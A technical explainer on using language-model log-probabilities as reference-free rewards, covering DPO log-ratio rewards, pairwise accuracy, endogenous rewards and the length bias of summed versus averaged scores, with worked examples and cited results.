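# Reference-free log-probability rewards and their length bias

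## Token log-probabilities, reward models and preference tests

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could follow a prompt. A reference-free log-probability reward uses that probability to score an answer, so more probable answers score higher. This requires access to the model's probabilities, but no human judge or further training. Researchers have used these scores to grade machine translations and summaries, to check whether chat models rank good answers above bad ones, and to train new models.

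The probabilities a language model assigns to the words of two answers to the same prompt carry some information about which answer is better. They also depend on how common the phrasing is, how long the answer is and which texts the model learned from, and these influences can't be separated using the probabilities alone.

### From token probabilities to a response log-probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model takes the prompt and the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To get the probability of a whole response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, given a prompt $x$, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability:

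$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A product of several hundred numbers below one soon becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so in practice everyone takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the response log-probability. Probabilities are at most 1, so each term is negative, or zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1. Adding a token therefore either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

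Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and two answers of four tokens each, with made-up probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Position | "It is Paris." | Log | "It is Lyon." | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It: 0.5 | −0.69 | It: 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 2 | is: 0.8 | −0.22 | is: 0.8 | −0.22 |
| 3 | Paris: 0.9 | −0.11 | Lyon: 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 4 | full stop: 0.5 | −0.69 | full stop: 0.5 | −0.69 |
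| Whole response | 0.18 | −1.71 | 0.002 | −6.21 |

The right answer's total log-probability is 4.50 higher, and the whole difference comes from the third token. Both answers have four tokens, so dividing by four doesn't change their order (−0.43 against −1.55). When answers differ in length, the sum and the average can rank them differently.

A response's log-probability measures how typical the text is of what the model would write, so it reflects correctness only to the extent that typical text is also correct. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives an example in which a wrong translation scores much better than a correct one. A German sentence says that a man is not ill, he just has quite a hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means a male cat. Prism-src, a metric that scores a translation by its average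 token log-probability under a translation model, gives the human translation −1.6 and gives −0.4 to a translation in which the man "has only one powerful cat".

Deutsch and colleagues found the cat translation by searching for outputs with high Prism-src scores, so it proves that a blunder can score well but gives little evidence of how often that happens. Their comparison of whole translation systems is better evidence. It used data from a 2019 evaluation campaign in which 10 to 20 systems competed on each language pair. On German to English, only one system scored lower than the human reference translations. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that translation models trained on the same data learn similar patterns and mistakes, so a metric built on one of them rewards output from the others. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports a related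 "self-evaluation bias", in which log-probability metrics can unfairly favour text from the model that computes them. Computing the metric with a different model can change the ranking of the same systems.

### Classifier reward models and pairwise accuracy

The more common way to grade answers is to train a model to do it. People can't write a formula for a good answer, but they can choose between two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train the early ChatGPT, relies on these choices. Labellers compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted rewards. Each preference pair in the data consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.

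Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard recipe for a classifier reward model. Developers copy a language model and replace its final layers, which would normally predict the next token, with a linear layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$. To connect that number to human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

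$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for the rewards of the two responses, $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}))$, averaged over the preference pairs. Suppose the chosen response gets a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1. The formula then predicts the human choice with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the rewards swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes harder on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

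Only the difference between the two rewards appears in the formula. Add 100 to both and the predicted preference stays exactly the same, which means that a single reward of, say, 3.2 tells us nothing until there is another reward for the same prompt to hold it against. Reward models also differ a good deal in the scale of their outputs. For that reason, as Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, explain, benchmarks usually compare reward models by their verdicts on pairs:

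$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\, y_c,\, y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A reward model that scores the chosen response higher in 70 of 100 pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 70%, regardless of the score margins. Random guessing gets 50%.

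The highest accuracy a method can realistically reach depends on the test set. Lambert and colleagues put the practical limit at 60 to 70% on some older preference test sets, because the human labellers disagreed. An accuracy of 65% could be close to the best possible on one dataset and mediocre on another. They tried to avoid this problem in their own benchmark, RewardBench, by using pairs in which one answer is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. They later tried reference-free scoring on it.

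Pairwise accuracy can be measured for any numerical score computed from a prompt and a response, including a response log-probability taken directly from a language model.

### The DPO log-ratio reward

Many ordinary chat models can double as reward models because of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method uses the model in training, $\pi$, and a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is usually the model from which preference training starts, which has already learned from example answers but not yet from comparisons.

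Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally looks for a model that earns high rewards while paying a penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. For any reward function this problem has an exact best solution. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that the reward appears as a function of the best model $\pi$:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

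The first term is the log-ratio reward. It equals the response log-probability under the trained model minus the response log-probability under the reference model, times $\beta$, and it is positive when preference training has made the response more probable than it was at the start. The second term contains a normalising constant:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

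This sum runs over every response the model could possibly give, so nobody can compute it exactly, and even estimating it is expensive. Fortunately it depends on the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

because $\beta \log Z(x)$ occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only this difference, and so does pairwise accuracy.

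In the French example, suppose the trained model gives "It is Paris." a probability of 0.18 and "It is Lyon." a probability of 0.002, as above, while the reference model gave them 0.09 and 0.016. Training has doubled the first probability and cut the second to an eighth, so the logarithms of the ratios are 0.69 and −2.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio rewards are 0.069 and −0.208. The Bradley-Terry formula converts their difference, 0.277, into a probability of 0.57 that a labeller prefers the Paris answer, without requiring the value of $Z(x)$.

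Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on training from human feedback, implements the comparison in a few lines of code. The four inputs are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each under the trained model and the reference model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, also use the cancellation of $Z(x)$ to compare several responses to one prompt, given a suitable training objective. The terms do not cancel across prompts, because each prompt has its own unknown $Z(x)$, so we cannot use log-ratio rewards to determine whether an answer about France is better than one about cooking.

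Preference tests of reward models can compare log-ratios as well as classifier rewards. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) audited 17 reward models of both types for bias against African American Language. It treated the completion with the higher reward as the model's choice, which for DPO models was the one with the higher log-ratio.

### Two meanings of "reference-free"

$Z(x)$ drops out of the comparison because it is the same for both responses. The reference model's log-probability generally differs between the two, so omitting it changes the score. The score then becomes $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the response log-probability times a positive constant that does not affect which response wins. Lambert and colleagues call this a "reference free reward" and suggest it when the reference model is unavailable or computing power is short. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gets the same score by setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y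 \mid x)$ to 1 when the reference model is missing, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ as a reward in training and applies the clearer term "reference-policy-free" to algorithms without a reference model.

The clearer term would have avoided some confusion, because "reference-free" already had another meaning. In the evaluation of machine translation and summarization, a reference is a text that a human has written or approved as correct. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys metrics that work without such a text, a practice also known as quality estimation. One approach it lists is to score a text by its probability under another language model. Yan and colleagues apply this older meaning to reward models. Their "reference-free"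 reward model takes only the question and the response as input, whereas their "reference-based" one also takes the correct answer.

The two meanings are independent of each other, and existing scores show several of the combinations:

- Prism-src uses no human translation and subtracts no second model's log-probability, so it is reference-free in both senses.
- The DPO log-ratio reward needs no correct answer to compare with, so Yan and colleagues would count it as reference-free, yet it cannot do without a reference model.
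- BARTScore, a metric that *BARTScore* (2021) introduced with the argument that evaluating text is itself a text-generation problem, can go the other way. In the version that *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes out, one model reads a human-written sentence and then averages the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens. It has a reference text and no reference model.

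*GPTScore* (2023) compares metrics and lists human-written text as optional for BARTScore but required for older word-matching metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. Probability scores like BARTScore remain in use, and *DiffScore* (2026) takes BARTScore as its main point of comparison. From here on, "reference-free" means that a score uses no reference model, whether or not it uses human-written text.

### Plain log-probabilities on preference pairs

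Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, come closest to answering the practical question directly. They took chat models already trained on preferences, by DPO or by reinforcement learning, and measured how often each model gave the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This measure, which they call ranking accuracy, is pairwise accuracy with a reference-free score, apart from the treatment of exact ties. They distinguish it from the log-ratio test that RewardBench applies to DPO models, and consider it more important in practice because users get text sampled from the model, not from a ratio of two models.

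Most of the models scored below 60% on common preference datasets. That figure needs careful reading because on one dataset, UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the model ranked four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing would do about once in 24 tries. The results on AlpacaFarm, where guessing would score 50%, are easier to interpret. Four models (Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat) gave the higher probability to the answer most people preferred only 40 to 42% of the time.

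Disagreement among labellers does not seem to explain this. Chen and colleagues also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect preference training would have produced from the same starting models, treating the recorded votes as the true preferences. The median over a range of $\beta$ values was 93% for Gemma and 99% for the other three models.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's overall quality. Still, the AlpacaFarm result is discouraging for the idea that raw probabilities can pick the better answer. Length may be part of the problem, because chosen responses are usually longer and more tokens mean a lower summed log-probability. Dividing by length raised the same four models' accuracy to 53 or 54%, which is better than chance but too low to rely on for any single pair.

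## What is lost when the reference model is dropped

The DPO log-ratio reward is a difference between two response log-probabilities. Leave out the constant $\beta$, move the reference model's term to the other side, and the equation gives the contents of a reference-free score:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The log-ratio measures how far preference training raised or lowered the probability of the response. The other term, which a reference-free score includes, measures how probable the response already was before that training. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same identity for single tokens, comparing a model before and after further training on good examples of writing.

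The added term can reverse a verdict. Take a preference pair with these made-up values:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's log-probability | −120 | −90 | −30 |
| Reference model's log-probability | −130 | −92 | −38 |
| Log-ratio | 10 | 2 | 8 |

In this example, preference training made the chosen response about 22,000 times more probable and the rejected one only about 7 times more probable, so the log-ratio is correctly higher for the chosen response, by 8. But the starting model gave the rejected response a log-probability 38 higher. Training reduced that gap to 30, so the reference-free score is still higher for the rejected response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a labeller prefers the chosen response if it uses the log-ratios, but 0.05 if it uses the reference-free scores.

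A starting gap of 38 is not unusual. If the average log-probability per token is −1.2, an extra 32 tokens (a sentence or two) produce a gap of about that size.

Better training would not necessarily fix the problem. Chen and colleagues derived their figures for perfect preference training from a formula for the optimal model $\pi^*$. If $p$ is the true share of labellers who prefer the chosen response, then

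$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The last term is the difference between the two log-ratios. It is positive whenever a majority prefers the chosen response, so under perfect training the log-ratio always ranks the two responses correctly. The plain probabilities do so only if this term is larger than the reference model's starting gap. In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, that requires a majority of about 98%. If 95% of labellers preferred the chosen response, a perfectly trained model would still give the rejected one the higher probability. With $\beta = 0.01$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, a majority of 60% would be enough. The accuracy of a reference-free score therefore depends partly on $\beta$, a training setting that someone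 who downloads the model may not know.

The log-ratio can also rank responses badly. Suppose a garbled response has a log-probability of −400 under the trained model and −412 under the reference model. Its log-ratio is 12, higher than the chosen response's 10, although the model would practically never write it. Its reference-free score is 280 below the chosen response's. For text this far from anything in the preference data, the reference model's probabilities are useful information, and subtracting them removes it.

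### How far preference training moves the ranking

The example matters because preference training mostly failed to overcome the starting gaps in experiments by Chen and colleagues. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. For 1,000 random training pairs, they tracked whether the model gave the chosen response the higher probability. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs by the time the held-out loss was lowest. The loss had kept falling mainly because the margins grew on pairs that were already in the right order.

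They also proved that if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability higher than the chosen one's by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the worked pair, $c = 38$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the loss would have to fall to 0.022. It started at 0.69 and has come down to 0.37. Training can therefore remove most of the DPO loss on this pair without changing which response the model is more likely to write.

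Published models show the same pattern. The table gives the pairwise accuracies (%) that Chen and colleagues measured on the HH-RLHF test set and on Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a collection of machine-written answers.

| Model | HH-RLHF, summed score | HH-RLHF, averaged score | Synthetic, summed score | Synthetic, averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 65.9 | 81.5 |
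| Llama-2-7B | 46.3 | 52.1 | 77.9 | 93.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.2 | 52.0 | 75.4 | 94.5 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 46.7 | 51.8 | 77.8 | 94.3 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 46.1 | 51.4 | 77.7 | 94.4 |
| Zephyr-7B-SFT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 78.9 | 94.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 46.5 | 50.9 | 79.6 | 95.1 |

On HH-RLHF, it hardly matters which model computes the summed score. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, does as well as Zephyr-7B-DPO. With 1,000 pairs per dataset, a difference of about one point is within sampling error. Llama, Tulu and Zephyr each appear before and after preference training, and that training changes accuracy by no more than 2.5 points in any column.

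Reference-free scores do well on the synthetic pairs, where the averaged score picks the chosen answer more than 90% of the time for every 7B model in the table. But Zephyr-7B-SFT had already reached 94.3% before its preference training, which added less than a percentage point. Nearly all of the accuracy came from the reference model's log-probability, the term that DPO subtracts, which happened to agree with the labels on this dataset. Accuracy depends far more on the test set than on the model, so high reference-free accuracy on one benchmark is weak evidence of high accuracy on another.

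Chen and colleagues also asked whether a model that ranks answers better writes better ones. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to a baseline. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the margins too far damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. So training that succeeds in making the plain probabilities match the labels could still make the model's answers worse.

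The exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the optimum and the loss threshold follow from algebra and hold for models of any size.

### Does a missing reference amount to a neutral one?

Software for preference training often describes the reference-free score as a log-ratio with a neutral reference. According to the documentation for Cerebras's DPO loss function, the `reference_free` option makes the loss "implicitly use a reference model that assigns equal probability to all responses". Yale NLP's *RefDPO*, the code for *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, adapts its loss from the original DPO repository and uses the same wording. With the option on, the code computes the difference between the reference model's two log-probabilities and then simply replaces it with zero.

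No language model could assign equal probability to all responses. The probabilities must add up to 1, and there are infinitely many possible responses, because adding a token to any response makes a longer one. If all of them had the same probability, the total would be either infinite or zero. *Reward Auditor* sets $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to 1 by convention, which has the same effect on rankings as equal probabilities would. This isn't a probability distribution either, since a single response would already have probability 1.

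If responses have a maximum length, a reference model could in principle give every possible response the same probability, which would cancel when we compare two responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, the number of possible responses is finite. But each extra token multiplies that number by 32,000, so about 99.997% of the possible responses have exactly 1,000 tokens. This "neutral" model would therefore write gibberish up to the limit nearly every time.

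A more natural picture of a language model that knows nothing is one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, $1/V$, at every position. The log-probability of a response of $N$ tokens is then $-N \log V$, and subtracting it gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) + N \log V$$

For $V = 32{,}000$, $\log V$ is about 10.4 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Suppose the chosen response in the worked pair has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 75. Subtracting this reference adds about 1,037 to the chosen response's score and 778 to the rejected one's, so the chosen response now scores 229 higher instead of 30 lower. This ranking is correct, but only because the chosen response is longer. Any additional token raises the score if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 32,000, as it easily does for most filler. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would make the problem slightly worse,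 adding 11.8 nats for each token in the response.

So two references that both sound uninformed rank the same pair in opposite orders, entirely because of length. It is more accurate to say that the reference-free option removes a term from the formula. Calling it a comparison with an even-handed model suggests that the reward has already been corrected for length.

With the option on, the function in Yale NLP's code computes a loss that ignores the reference model, but it still subtracts the reference log-probabilities when computing the two rewards it returns for monitoring. Unless the calling program supplies zeros for those log-probabilities, a developer who calculates accuracy from the rewards is using the log-ratio, which is not what the training optimises.

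### Why people leave the reference out

People often have to drop the reference model because they can't get it or identify it. A developer may release the finished chat model without its starting checkpoint, or never say which checkpoint preference training began from. Guessing the checkpoint is risky because subtracting the wrong model's log-probabilities replaces one error with another. Lambert and colleagues tested both a missing and a wrong reference on RewardBench, and accuracy fell when the reference was missing.

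Memory is the other common reason for dropping the reference model. A model of 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a reference model of the same size doubles that. Memory is less of a concern when the responses are known in advance. Yale NLP ran the reference model over the UltraFeedback preference pairs once and stored two extra numbers with each pair, so the reference model need not be in memory during training. Anyone testing a reward model on a fixed benchmark could likewise run the two models one after the other. These methods fail only when the responses are new, as in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers at every step and the reference model has to score each of them.

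### The case for likelihood as a reward

Some researchers defend the plain probability as the better reward, even when a reference model is available. Part of the argument for SimPO, a training method without a reference model, is that users receive text from the model itself. Chen and colleagues make the same point in favour of ranking accuracy. This is a good reason to care about the model's probabilities, but it doesn't establish that probable answers are good.

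Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, try to supply that missing step. They claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that watches an expert act and infers which reward the expert was pursuing. It goes as follows:

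1. Treat the training text as the expert's behaviour, with each token as one action.
2. Look for the action values (an estimate, for each possible next token, of the reward still to come) that best explain this behaviour. In the version that Li and colleagues use, this is the same optimisation problem as next-token prediction.
3. The model's logits, the raw numbers that it converts into token probabilities, therefore already solve the problem.
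4. A standard formula turns action values back into a reward for each token:

$$r_t = \alpha \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + V_t - V_{t+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $V_t$ is the value of the text so far, also computed from the logits. When we sum the rewards over the tokens of a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V_1$, where $V_1$ depends only on the prompt. When we compare two responses to the same prompt, $V_1$ cancels, as $Z(x)$ did in DPO, so the endogenous reward ranks them the same way as the summed score. If the model has had no preference training, the summed score is the term that DPO subtracts.

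The algebra in the derivation is sound, but calling the result a reward assumes that the expert, meaning the writers of the training text, produces better responses more often. That is believable for a few thousand carefully written demonstrations and much less so for the open web. Li and colleagues explain that a response gets a higher reward if it occurs frequently in the training data. By that reasoning, a popular misconception would get a higher reward too.

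Their guarantee is also looser than it sounds. They prove that the predicted preference probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the response length and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any context. Since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, the bound with $\alpha = 1$ and 500 tokens is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004. No real model is likely to be that accurate on every possible token. The proof also assumes that all responses have the same length, so it does not cover differences in length, which are the biggest problem for summed scores.

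Li and colleagues applied the endogenous reward to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. It averaged 70.2%. The best trained reward model in their comparison, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, and asking the same Qwen model to judge the answers gave at most 64.6%. For the trained reward models, the average equals the plain mean of the scores in chat, mathematics, code and safety, but for the endogenous reward that mean would be 71.5%, so the averages may not use the same weighting. It is therefore fair to say only that the endogenous reward roughly matched the best trained model, which is still surprisingly good for a score that needed no preference labels.

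Likelihood's accuracy was 84.7% on chat and 91.2% on safety, but 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where a plausible answer can easily be wrong. On the comparisons that the benchmark classes as hard, it was 49.4%, no better than guessing. The trained reward models were also weak in these categories (Skywork scored 60.6% on mathematics and 46.6% on the hard comparisons), so the weakness is not unique to likelihood.

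The score also responds strongly to instructions. Li and colleagues tested the same questions with different system prompts, each describing what people in one field value. With the prompt for academia, the model picked the answer preferred in academia 76.9% of the time. With the prompt for entertainment, accuracy on the same academic pairs fell to 30.4%. They count this as an advantage because a user can redirect the reward without any training, but a careless prompt can also make the reward score the worse answer higher.

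Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, likewise start from the idea that every language model defines a reward model without any change to its architecture, but, as their title indicates, they rate that reward model less highly. Li and colleagues call their results initial and warn that a model rewarded for agreeing with its own learned patterns could reinforce errors and harmful biases.

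### What happens when a model trains on its own likelihood

A score that ranks finished answers fairly well may still be a poor target for training, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy of the same model to compute the reward. The trained model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

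It may seem odd that a model can improve by consulting itself. The DPO derivation suggests an explanation. The best model there is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$. If the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, this becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 11, and a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 2,048 times as probable. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it still shifts probability toward the responses that were already most likely, without any outside information about correctness. This helps if the most likely answer is right more often than a random sample, which is plausible in mathematics. In Li and colleagues' example, the untrained model drifts into nonsense and Python code partway through a solution, while the trained one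 solves the problem concisely.

Open-ended writing has no single right answer for a model to concentrate on. Wang and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on such writing and describe a "Triviality Bias", a drift towards high-probability, formulaic text with less variety. To see their argument for a single token, suppose a frozen model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that samples words at those rates gets an average reward of −1.03, while one that always picks the top word gets −0.69. No mixture does better, so the reward alone does nothing to keep the other two words in use.

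Wang and colleagues' benchmark scores show less damage than this argument might suggest. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on high-quality writing, then applied reinforcement learning with the averaged score as the reward. Eight of nine writing scores improved over the first stage alone, and the ninth, for creative text generation, fell from 85.8 to 84.7. The score on LongBench-Write, a test of very long texts, rose from 83.1 to 84.5. With another starting model, DeepWriter-8B, the score for literature and arts fell from 70.6 to 69.6, while most others rose. Claude and GPT-4o graded the texts, and scores for individual texts may not reflect that many texts have become alike.

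*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a model write out its reasoning and then rewards it by the log-probability it gives to a known correct answer. Of the rewards compared, this was the only one that performed well in every set-up, including long answers that no program can check. The information about correctness comes from the answer in the dataset. A model that scores its own response has no such answer to rely on, so the paper does not test whether likelihood works as a reward in that case.

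Wang and colleagues propose to fix triviality by bringing back a reference model. They add to each token's log-probability a multiple of the log-ratio between its probability under the model after the writing stage and its probability under the model before it. A weight shrinks this addition towards zero for tokens to which the model already gives a probability near one, so the extra reward goes to words that are typical of good writing but not obvious. On the Qwen model, the corrected reward beat the plain one on all nine writing scores, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. For a model trained on mathematics, it raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 48.9 to 50.2.

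## Summing favours short responses, averaging can favour long ones

Dividing each answer's summed log-probability by its length raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on Chen and colleagues' synthetic pairs by 19 points, with no change to the model or the answers.

### One pair, two verdicts

It is easier to follow the arithmetic in costs. The cost of a token is its log-probability without the minus sign, so probable tokens are cheap. If a response has $n$ tokens with a mean cost of $h$, then

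$$\text{summed score} = -nh, \qquad \text{averaged score} = -h$$

Take two responses to the same prompt, with made-up values:

| | Tokens | Mean cost per token | Summed score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 20 | 1.0 | −20 | −1.0 |
| Response B | 100 | 0.6 | −60 | −0.6 |

The summed score favours A by 40, and the averaged score favours B by 0.4. To find out how much of the gap of 40 comes from length, let $\bar h$ be the midpoint of the two mean costs and $\bar n$ the midpoint of the two lengths. Then

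$$S_A - S_B = -\big[\,\bar h\,(n_A - n_B) + \bar n\,(h_A - h_B)\,\big]$$

where $S$ is the summed score. The equation is exact for any two responses, because the cross terms cancel when one multiplies out the brackets. Here $\bar h$ is 0.8 and $\bar n$ is 60, so

$$S_A - S_B = -\big[0.8 \times (-80) + 60 \times 0.4\big] = 64 - 24 = 40$$

In the summed score, A gains 64 by being 80 tokens shorter than B and loses 24 because its tokens have a lower average log-probability. The averaged score keeps only the difference in log-probability per token, which favours B.

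The 64 may not all be length bias. If most of B is padding, A should get some credit for leaving it out. The split shows where the gap comes from, but judging whether the shorter response is better requires reading both.

The same algebra shows when the two scores can disagree. Suppose A is the shorter response. The sum favours A if $n_A h_A < n_B h_B$, and the average favours A if $h_A < h_B$. A response that is both shorter and cheaper per token is also cheaper in total, so whenever the average favours the shorter response, the sum does too. They disagree only if

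$$1 < \frac{h_A}{h_B} < \frac{n_B}{n_A}$$

In the example, the ratio of summed log-probabilities is 1.67 and the length ratio is 5, so the condition holds. When the lengths are equal, the right-hand side is 1, so the sum and the average can't disagree. Whenever they do disagree, the sum picks the shorter response and the average picks the longer one.

Whenever dividing by length changed which answer Llama-2-7B-Chat scored higher, the higher score moved from the shorter answer to the longer one. Accuracy rose by 19 points because the longer answer was usually the chosen one in those pairs. The same division would lower accuracy on a dataset whose better answers are mostly short. On HH-RLHF, where the longer answer in such pairs is less often the chosen one, the gain was only 3 to 6 points.

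The scores differ most when one response is much longer and both have similar negative log-probabilities per token. For a response five times as long to score higher on the sum, its mean negative log-probability per token has to be less than a fifth of the other's. Chat answers often differ fivefold in length, but two fluent answers probably rarely differ that much in their means, so the shorter one scores higher in nearly all such comparisons. When the answers have 100 and 110 tokens, the longer one needs a mean only about 9% lower to score higher.

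### Why long responses have low sums

The summed score depends on the probability of one exact wording, and a long answer shares its probability with all of its paraphrases.

A model might reply "I don't know." to 1% of requests for a particular explanation and give a good 200-token explanation the other 99% of the time. If the explanation has 66 places where either of two wordings would work equally well, there are about $7 \times 10^{19}$ versions of it. If these are all equally probable, each has a log-probability of about −45.8, compared with −4.6 for "I don't know." The summed score favours "I don't know." by 41, although the model gives an explanation 99 times as often.

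Averaging reverses this ranking, which helps explain why people started dividing by length. If "I don't know." is four tokens long, its average log-probability is −1.15 per token, while each version of the explanation averages −0.23.

### Why dividing by length is not neutral

Division would remove the effect of length if the expected cost per token were the same in short and long responses. Usually it isn't. Suppose that every token costs $b$ and that getting started adds a fixed opening cost $a$. A response of $n$ tokens then costs $a + bn$ in total, which rises with length, and $b + a/n$ per token, which falls. With $a = 6$ and $b = 0.5$:

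| Tokens | Total cost | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 56 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 106 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 206 | 0.515 |

This model has no term for quality, yet the sum always favours the shortest response and the average always favours the longest. The bias from averaging weakens as responses grow, but the bias from summing does not. Going from 200 to 400 tokens lowers the summed score by 100 but raises the averaged score by only 0.015. When averages are used, the opening penalty therefore matters a great deal between a phrase and a paragraph, but very little between two long essays unless their averages are nearly equal.

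In real responses, early tokens tend to have lower log-probabilities because they determine so much of what follows. Before the first sentence, the topic may be clear, but the angle, format and level of detail are still open. Later tokens are more predictable because they follow from the text already written. For example, a person's name may have a low probability the first time it appears and a probability close to 1 the fifth time.

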